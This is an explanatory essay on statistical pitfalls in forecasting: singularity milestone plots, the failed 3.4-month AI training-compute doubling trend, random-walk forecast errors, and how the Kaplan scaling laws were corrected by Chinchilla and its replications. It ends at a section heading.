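On a logarithmic scale, R depends only on the distance between the two neighbouring points. The points are equally dense all along the scale, so these distances have the same distribution among events a billion years old as among events a century old, apart from small effects at the two ends. R therefore comes from one fixed distribution, whatever the value of a. Taking logarithms gives

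log(gap) = log(a) + log(1 − R).

The plot shows log(gap) against log(a), so the points scatter around a line of slope 1. The last term does not depend on age, so it moves the whole line down and adds the same amount of noise everywhere.

If an average of m events occur for every factor of e (about 2.718) in age, the probability that R is below r is close to rᵐ. Twenty events spread over eight powers of ten give an m of about 1.1, so R is almost equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the typical gap is a little under half the event's age. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.44 of a power of ten. That is small compared with the range of eight powers of ten, so the expected R² is about 0.96.

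For example, the first sixteen decimals of π are 14 15 92 65 35 89 79 32. Raising ten to the powers 1.4, 1.5, 9.2 and so on gives the ages of eight imaginary events.

| Age of event (years) | Gap to next event (years) | Gap ÷ age |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 billion | 791 million | 0.50 |
| 794 million | 715 million | 0.90 |
| 79.4 million | 76.3 million | 0.96 |
| 3.162 million | 3.159 million | 1.00 |
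| 3,162 | 1,577 | 0.50 |
| 1,585 | 1,553 | 0.98 |
| 31.6 | 6.5 | 0.21 |
| 25.1 | none | |

On logarithmic axes, the best straight line through these seven gaps has a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.995, so the digits of π show nearly the same acceleration as the history of life and technology.

Korotayev's R² of 0.999 is higher than the 0.96 expected from random dates, and perfectly even spacing gives an R² of 1, so the real milestones are probably spaced more evenly than random dates would be. This is weak evidence for a law of history, because people choosing events for a timeline tend to fill empty stretches and avoid crowding. Modis's list also merges events from several sources into single milestones, which removes many of the shortest gaps.

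Any list of milestones whose dates are spread out on a logarithmic scale will also put the singularity near the present, because the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing as their ages do. Kevin Kelly argues more broadly on his blog, The Technium, that any such graph puts the singularity at "now" whenever somebody draws it. That is too strong for every possible list. If milestones had come once a century, for example, the gaps would form a horizontal line at 100 years.

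Korotayev's date of 2029 is a little later than the present used in Modis's list, but nearly all the information about that date comes from the last few events, because measuring from 2029 instead of 2000 changes the age of a million-year-old event by only 0.003%. A commenter found the same weakness in *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled*, an essay about a similar plot of economic growth. Moving the end date from 2020 to 2050 or 2100 shifted the latest points enough for a straight line to pass nearly through them.

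### Memory and the choice of events

In 2006 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones and then gave reasons to distrust it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He placed the start of modern humans' migration out of Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at about 64. Halving the interval each time leads to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He allowed an error of about 10% in each date.

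Schmidhuber then pointed out that he was born in 1963, wanted to see the singularity himself, and might have picked the events that suited him. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the printing press in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. This historian would have continued to halve the gaps and expected history to converge in about 1540.

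Schmidhuber suggested that people's memories and history books may give equal space to intervals that double in length as they go further back, so that the past two centuries get as much space as the four centuries before them. A list drawn from these sources would have about the same number of events in every doubling of age. The null model assumes the same spread of dates, so his suggestion offers a reason why real lists might have that spread.

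In a 2002 article, Modis used the spacing between milestones to measure growth in complexity, assuming that all the milestones were equally important. If a list includes the telephone but leaves out ancient inventions of similar importance, the recent gaps will be too short compared with the earlier ones. To reduce the influence of any one person's judgement, he gathered thirteen lists from different sources, with 12 to 47 events each, according to the online encyclopedia 3rabica. He preferred an S-shaped curve to an exponential one and concluded that the pace of change was already near its maximum. He became a strong critic of the idea of a technological singularity.

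Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked his milestones selectively mainly by plotting fifteen lists, which all showed a similar line. Modis had gathered most of them from other people's work. Korotayev adds a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently of Modis and from different sources. Its singularity falls in 2027, two years from the one in Modis's data.

Agreement among the lists makes it unlikely that Kurzweil picked events to suit his argument, but it is much weaker evidence against a bias that all the compilers share. Schmidhuber noted that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporary and presumably had a similar bias. If people generally remember the past on a logarithmic scale, a hundred independent lists will agree and converge on the present.

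### When the spacing could be real

Real events could also be spread in the way the null model assumes, so the plot does not rule out a real acceleration.

Population growth is one possible reason. If each person has the same small chance of producing a milestone in any year, the number of milestones per year is proportional to the population. If the population also follows von Foerster's hyperbola, milestones will be spread uniformly on a logarithmic scale of time before the singularity, and the line of slope 1 would reflect something that really happened. Dividing Korotayev's formula by von Foerster's gives a little over one milestone per century for every billion people. But this can explain only the human part of the plot, as the 2006 blog post acknowledged, and not earlier milestones such as the first complex cells.

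Old lists of milestones could help to separate the two possibilities. If the acceleration is real, milestones chosen by a historian in 1525 or 1900 should converge on roughly the same date as those chosen today, but if it comes from memory, they should converge on the historian's own time. Schmidhuber's historian is imaginary, so the example only illustrates this test.

New milestones are a poor test of Korotayev's formula because somebody has to choose them. The formula makes each gap between milestones about half of the time remaining until 2029. After a milestone in 2000, the next ones should have come in about 2014, 2021 and 2025, with another in early 2027. Korotayev interprets 2029 as roughly when the pace of change will begin to slow, and does not expect it to become infinite. Someone could easily find an advance in AI for each of the predicted dates, and a sceptic could about as easily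 say that none of them compares with agriculture or writing. Von Foerster's formula for world population was easier to refute because demographers count people without reference to the curve.

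## OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute

People can estimate the computation used to train an AI system without reference to any curve, just as they can estimate world population. In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. The trend failed almost immediately. In mid-2020 the largest known training run used roughly 1/300 of the computation the trend implied.

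Researchers call this quantity training compute, or just compute. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model.

### What OpenAI plotted

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported a more than 300,000-fold rise in training compute since 2012. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold rise. The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

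The post's chart, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed about 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. The series began with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom. The system that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

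OpenAI counted the operations directly where possible. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, at about 0.75 billion steps per image. Each step counts as two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as running the network, which gives a total of just under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. When a paper gave too little detail for this, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

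A rise of 300,000-fold is about 18 doublings. AlexNet appeared in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months later, so those two systems alone imply a doubling time of about 3.4 months.

Training compute does not measure what a system can do, so even a perfectly steady compute trend would not give the rate at which AI improves. OpenAI described compute as "one input to AI progress", along with data and better algorithms. The same post listed some important results that had needed little compute, and left them out of the trend. One was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, which took less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. In a later analysis, *AI and efficiency*, OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, matched its level of play a year later with an eighth of the compute.

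### The forecast for 2020

OpenAI noted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018), Carey called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued.

Doubling every 3.4 months means growing by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations in training, 300,000 times as many as AlexNet. The next system to set a clear record was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released at the end of May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had held, compute would have doubled about nine times by then, growing about 590-fold to 8 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 300.

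Alex Lyzhov pointed out the failure in a 2021 post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. He found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. His estimate of the gap was lower, roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, but that is still far too large for errors in the individual estimates to explain.

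Cost was an obvious obstacle to continuing the trend. One rough estimate puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million, and at the same price per operation a run on the trend line would have cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI had attributed most of the earlier growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and neither could continue at 11.5 times a year for long.

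### Why the estimates differ

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Several of the researchers then worked at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Its later update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, had about three times as many compute estimates and ran to May 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, covers language models since 2020. The table converts growth rates to doubling times where necessary.

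| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time (months) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 15 large runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 | – |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 notable systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 notable systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 (95%) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 exceptionally large runs | 2015–2022 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 (95%) |
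| Epoch AI | notable systems | 2010–2024 | 5.9 | 5.5–6.4 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at each date | 2010–2024 | 5.0 | 4.8–5.2 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 | 4.6–6.0 (90%) |

For the years OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time using twice as many systems, so OpenAI had described that period fairly well. But the interval for the doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or from about 20-fold to 4-fold growth a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, growth from AlphaGo Zero onward would have put the largest training run of mid-2020 at 15 times GPT-3's compute.

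The estimated doubling time depends on the dates chosen. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months from then until 2022, but 5.7 months for the whole period. The overall trend is slower than either half because the first half ends with several very large systems and the second starts with mostly ordinary ones. An analyst who splits the data just after an outlier can make growth look fast on both sides of the split. Moving the start date from 2012 to 2010 made almost no difference, but when OpenAI added results from 1959 onwards, it found a doubling time of about two years before 2012.

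AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, had the largest influence on the trend. Both generated their own training data by playing vast numbers of games, which took far more compute than most AI research of the time. They make growth look too fast if they come at the end of a series and too slow if they come at the start. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the ten largest systems at each date has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 without the two programs, and 3.3 with them.

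Keeping only record-setters makes this worse, because one outlier can prevent later systems from setting records. With the two AlphaGo programs included, Sevilla and colleagues counted only seven record-setters after 2016, and the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Without the two programs, there were nine. Sevilla and colleagues warned against fitting trends to records for this reason. OpenAI's requirement that systems use a lot of compute "for their time" favoured the same systems, though it did not strictly limit the sample to record-setters.

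Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the failure. Either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or a group of projects using unusually large amounts of compute had split off from the main trend in late 2015, and OpenAI had mixed the two. They preferred the second, partly because it fitted the later data better. But they had picked out the large projects by eye and then chosen a numerical threshold that reproduced the selection, and they acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. Other thresholds changed the estimates little, but the data that suggested the split cannot also independently test it.

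Epoch AI compared several curves using the Bayesian information criterion and cross-validation. For notable systems, no curve with a bend or a jump, and no hyperbola, reliably did better than simple exponential growth. For the ten largest systems at each date, a curve that slowed around 2018 scored best in all 1,000 resampled data sets, with or without the AlphaGo programs, although the date of the slowdown was uncertain by a year or more. Simple exponential growth and a slowdown in 2018 can therefore both be fair descriptions, depending on which systems the analyst counts.

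Epoch AI also checked its growth rate against models released after GPT-3. Growth by a factor of 4 a year from GPT-3 gives 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra that December, close to Epoch's estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ for the actual figures. However, the data used to calculate the growth rate included both models. Data up to June 2020 gave yearly growth factors of 3.2 for notable systems and 6.9 for the ten largest, which lead to forecasts for GPT-4 of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

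### Estimates and disclosures

AI companies now usually keep their training compute secret, so recent points on these charts are often outsiders' estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

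In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" in the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more. He had earlier guessed that the company's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks that some of them used less than 10²⁶. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

Errors of this kind do not cancel out if they mainly affect the newest systems. Suppose the estimates for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are four times too high. If measured growth over those six years were 5 times a year, true growth would be about 4 times a year, and the doubling time would be 6 months instead of 5.2. The true growth rate would be at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year.

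The disclosure also weakens the case for linking compute to capability. In 2018, OpenAI counted compute per model because it seemed the number most likely to reflect how powerful the best models were. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and considers training compute an inadequate indicator of what a model can do.

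### A random walk with drift

The intervals in the table show how precisely the data determine the slope of a line, assuming the systems scatter independently around it. They don't account for the line itself shifting over time, but technology forecasters have a null model that does.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

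y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, or average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Every shock is permanent, whereas if costs scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would not affect the next one.

To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the latest value and adds τ times the estimated drift. The estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes, which equals the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m. The values in between have no effect, so one unusual system at either end can shift the forecast.

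The forecast error has two sources:

- The τ shocks still to come are unpredictable. Each adds K² to the variance, for a total of τK².
- The estimated drift is itself an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the variances add up to

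K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For short forecasts, the first term dominates and the typical error grows as the square root of τ. Once τ exceeds m, uncertainty about the drift matters more and the error grows almost in proportion to τ. The analyst also has to estimate K from the same few changes, so the errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They used 53 technologies, including DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. Each forecast used only the latest six years of data, which give five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

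The forecast errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted size. Costs that had fallen unusually fast in one year tended to do so again in the next, and such persistent shocks add up to larger errors. When Farmer and Lafond added this persistence to the model, it matched the errors at every horizon from 1 to 20 years. They chose the amount of persistence to fit the errors, so the match in size is not independent evidence for the model, but a single value fitted all 20 horizons.

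They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the results apply only to technologies that turned out to improve. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, measured by K. The cost of transistors fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at a rate of 0.84 with a K of 0.83.

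This model forecasts with a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. The main alternative is Wright's law, which dates from 1936 and says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules on a similar data set in 2013. According to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied.

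The two laws should nearly tie if production grows exponentially, because the logarithm of cumulative production then rises in a straight line over time and both laws make the same prediction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Good forecasts from Moore's law are therefore weak evidence that time, rather than production, drives the improvement.

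### Six years of compute data

OpenAI published enough of its calculations to apply the formula roughly. The table shows the largest system for each year from 2012 to 2017. One petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations.

| Year | Largest system | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.0054 | |
| 2013 | Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | 0.0062 | 1.1× |
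| 2014 | VGG | 0.098 | 16× |
| 2015 | DeepSpeech2 | 0.30 | 3× |
| 2016 | Neural Machine Translation | 79 | 260× |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | about 1,600 | 20× |

Training compute grew on average about 12.5 times a year, close to OpenAI's figure, but no single year's growth was near that average. In natural logarithms, the drift is 2.5 a year and K is about 2.1, so a typical year's growth differs from the average by a factor of eight. Some of this variation arises because the systems did not appear exactly twelve months apart. Farmer and Lafond's relation between drift and noise would give a K of about 1.9, although the drift here is three times that of their fastest technology.

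GPT-3 came 2.6 years after AlphaGo Zero, so with five yearly changes, τ + τ²/m is 2.6 + 1.35, or 3.95. The standard deviation of the forecast is K times the square root of that, which is 4.1 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 60. A 95% range extends about 100,000-fold on either side of the central forecast. The upper end was implausible because no company could have paid for it, but the six values alone don't rule it out.

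Under this null model, a miss at least as large as the one in 2020 would occur about one time in four. The failure could therefore have happened without any change in the underlying process, and is poor evidence that AI research shifted in 2018. The six values do support the existence of a trend, since the test that Farmer and Lafond used to select technologies gives a p-value of 0.03 against zero drift. But the 95% interval for the drift runs from roughly no growth to more than a hundredfold a year, so a doubling time with two significant figures was far more precise than the data allowed.

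With a longer record of fifteen yearly changes instead of five, and the same K, τ + τ²/m would have fallen only from 3.95 to 3.05, because most of the variance comes from shocks that had not yet happened.

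## The 2020 scaling laws and their correction by Chinchilla

OpenAI's compute trend described how much computation researchers used, but not how much better their models became. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or training compute. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that the error of language models fell smoothly as a power of each of these. The team also worked out how to split a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the recommended split was badly wrong. The finding that error falls smoothly has held up, although the formula needed an extra term.

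These laws come from experiments rather than historical data. Researchers choose the model sizes and train the models themselves, so the data are not distorted by including only record-setting results, and anyone with enough chips can produce more. Nobody doubts that the error falls as models grow, but the exact shape of the curve and how far it holds beyond the largest experiment are open questions.

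### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%. Loss cannot reach zero on real text because language is not perfectly predictable.

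The laws use three other quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute. They are related by

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The factor of six comes from the same counting method as OpenAI's estimate for AlexNet. Running the model on one token takes two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes three times as many.

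In a power law, the loss L depends on N as

L = (N₀ / N)^α,

where N₀ and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives

log L = α log N₀ − α log N,

so the straight line on logarithmic axes has a slope of −α. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an α of about 0.076. Each doubling of the model therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

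### The 2020 split

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found similar straight lines for loss against data and loss against compute, and saw no sign of the lines bending at the upper end. They knew that the lines had to level off eventually, and estimated that this would happen by around a trillion parameters, where two of their formulas contradicted each other. They considered that figure uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

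Their advice on spending compute followed from the same experiments. For a fixed C, a larger model can see fewer tokens, so some size gives the lowest loss. They found that the best size and amount of data grow as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

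Developers followed this advice for two years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

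- They trained each model size for several different lengths and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave N ∝ C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the size with the lowest loss. This gave C^0.49.
- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

The formula was

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

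E is a floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. To find the best split, replace D with C / 6N and find the N at which the loss stops falling. The condition is

N^(α+β) = (αA / βB) × (C / 6)^β,

so the best N grows as C to the power β / (α + β). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, the exponent is exactly one half, and ten times the compute should go into a model 3.2 times larger with 3.2 times the data.

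Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the result on a new model. Their estimates put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

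This was a demanding out-of-sample test, because Chinchilla used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets. But Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different mix of training text and a different tokenizer. The test was also only one comparison. If the loss rises about equally fast on either side of the best size on a logarithmic scale, a 70-billion-parameter model will beat a 280-billion-parameter one whenever the best size is below 140 billion, and many exponents satisfy that condition.

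Gopher also wasn't the size that the 2020 formula recommended. For Gopher's training compute, that formula gives roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how one adjusts for batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between weight updates). Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two formulas more directly at 10²¹ operations, where the 2020 formula gave 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

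Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run, and these models are not counterexamples to the law.

### The floor

The 2020 claim that loss falls smoothly with scale survived Chinchilla, but a pure power law without a floor did not. The two versions are hard to tell apart on a short range of data. If the loss above the floor falls as C^−γ, then the slope of the whole curve on logarithmic axes is

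−γ × (L − E) / L.

Epoch AI's later refit of the Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.82 and a γ of 0.178. The slope of loss against compute on log-log axes is therefore −0.07 at a loss of 3.0, but only −0.03 at a loss of 2.2. The steeper slope is close to the 2020 exponent for compute, which Kaplan and colleagues put at 0.050 to 0.057 depending on how they treated batch size.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. One forecaster extends the curve with the floor, and another extends a straight line with a slope of −0.07. At ten times the compute, they predict losses of 2.60 and 2.55, which are hard to distinguish. At a thousand times, they predict 2.17 and 1.85. The straight line drops below the floor at about 1,300 times the compute.

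Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation by simulation. They generated losses from the Chinchilla formula over the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, counted compute as the 2020 study had, and fitted a power law without a floor. The fitted exponent was 0.066 to 0.069. Something close to the 2020 result could therefore have appeared even if the Chinchilla formula were exactly true.

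Loss also measures only how well a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, which is the issue in the debate over emergent abilities.

### Why the exponents differed

The best split of compute between model size and training data is hard to measure because loss changes little near the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. By Epoch AI's refit, Gopher's loss should have been only about 1% higher than the lowest achievable with the same compute, although a model with the best split could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. Small errors in measuring loss can therefore greatly change the estimated best size.

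Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 result to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. In the 2020 study, every model followed the same long schedule, and the losses for shorter training were measured partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. They argued that this made short training look worse than it was. They also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of theirs had more than 500 million.

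Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the schedule explanation along with several others. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters in more than 900 runs, on two collections of web text. They first imitated the 2020 method, then corrected one feature at a time. The table shows the exponent of C after each change.

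| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 with a fixed batch size and then adjusted it to 0.73 by calculation. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the rest of the 2020 method, they got 0.717, close to the adjusted value.

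The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For many small models, the best stopping point would have been around the end of warmup or earlier, so they needed extra tokens to get through it. This inflated the estimate of the optimal amount of data at small compute budgets. The study therefore underestimated how fast the optimal amount of data grows with compute and overestimated how fast the optimal model size grows.

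Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent by only about 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. Tuning the optimizer, with no decay, lowered the exponent by about 0.1 from its value with the shortened warmup. The 2020 study had used a batch of about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

None of these problems showed up in R², which was at least 0.993 for every exponent in the table. On RefinedWeb, the 95% confidence interval was 0.82 to 0.85 for the first method and 0.49 to 0.50 for the last. The intervals measured the noise around one method's line, and the choice of method affected the exponent far more than that noise did.

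### How leaving out embeddings gives an exponent of 0.73

Pearce and Song attributed most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of N. Kaplan and colleagues had done this because it gave cleaner trends across models of different depths. It affects the result because embeddings and the other parameters grow at different rates as models get larger.

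1. Let d be the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Embeddings grow in proportion to d. If the number of layers also grows with d, the other parameters grow as d³.
2. In a very small model, the embeddings dominate, so total size grows as d. Suppose the Chinchilla rule is right and the best D is proportional to total size. Then D also grows as d.
3. A researcher who leaves out the embeddings will count N as growing as d³, and compute, which is proportional to N × D, as growing as d⁴.
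4. The counted N therefore grows as C^(3/4), although the true exponent is one half.
5. In a very large model, the embeddings are negligible. N and D both grow as d³, and compute grows as d⁶. The exponent is one half however the researcher counts.

The models in the Chinchilla study have about as many embedding as non-embedding parameters when they have 10 million of the latter. The 2020 study's models ranged from far fewer than 10 million non-embedding parameters to far more. When Pearce and Song simulated that range with the Chinchilla formula, they got an exponent of 0.74 using the published constants and 0.78 using Epoch AI's.

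They also trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. With all parameters counted, four learning-rate schemes gave exponents from 0.46 to 0.58.

Both studies found that counting matters a great deal and the decay schedule does not, but they differ on how much of the gap remains unexplained. Porian and colleagues noted that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem and used about a thousandth of the compute. Counting probably matters most in models as small as Pearce and Song's, where embeddings make up much of the parameter count. The size of each effect depends on the order of the corrections, so the steps in the table are not fixed shares of the gap.

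Estimates of the exponent also differ from one half. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.53 for computer code. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 0.578 for OpenWebText2, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518 for the same dataset. They suspected that DeepSeek had trained its models on the same text more than once.

### Epoch AI's replication

The Chinchilla study also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to reproduce its single-formula estimate. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a published chart that showed each model's size and compute by the position of a point and its loss by the point's colour. They converted the chart to a format that lists every point's coordinates and colour, then matched the colours to the scale beside the chart. Because the scale had 256 colours, they could recover losses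 only to within about 0.01.

This produced 245 of the more than 400 runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unusually high losses, all with very few tokens per parameter, and checked that including them did not change their conclusions about the original fit. The table compares the constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
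|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, for two reasons. The article had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and with 10¹¹ tokens this difference raises the data penalty by about 13%. Even with unrounded constants, the misfit remained significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶). Hoffmann's team had also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They confirmed this to Besiroglu and colleagues.

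The strongest sign of a problem was the published confidence interval for the exponent of N, which ran from 0.454 to 0.455 and did not contain the estimate of 0.46 printed beside it. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published one would have needed 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated it by refitting the formula to random samples of their data, but each refit stopped close to its starting values, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

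The original, mistaken constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The refit gives a ratio of about 20 and an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two methods, so the correction strengthened the main conclusion.

The standard error of B is more than half of B, because a larger B with a larger β gives nearly the same curve. Like the 0.4 and 0.3 of the Titius–Bode law, the individual constants deserve little weight. The ratio β / (α + β) is much better determined, with a standard error of 0.02. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise finds that the advice on splitting compute holds up when parts of the original analysis change.

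### Fitting small runs and predicting large ones

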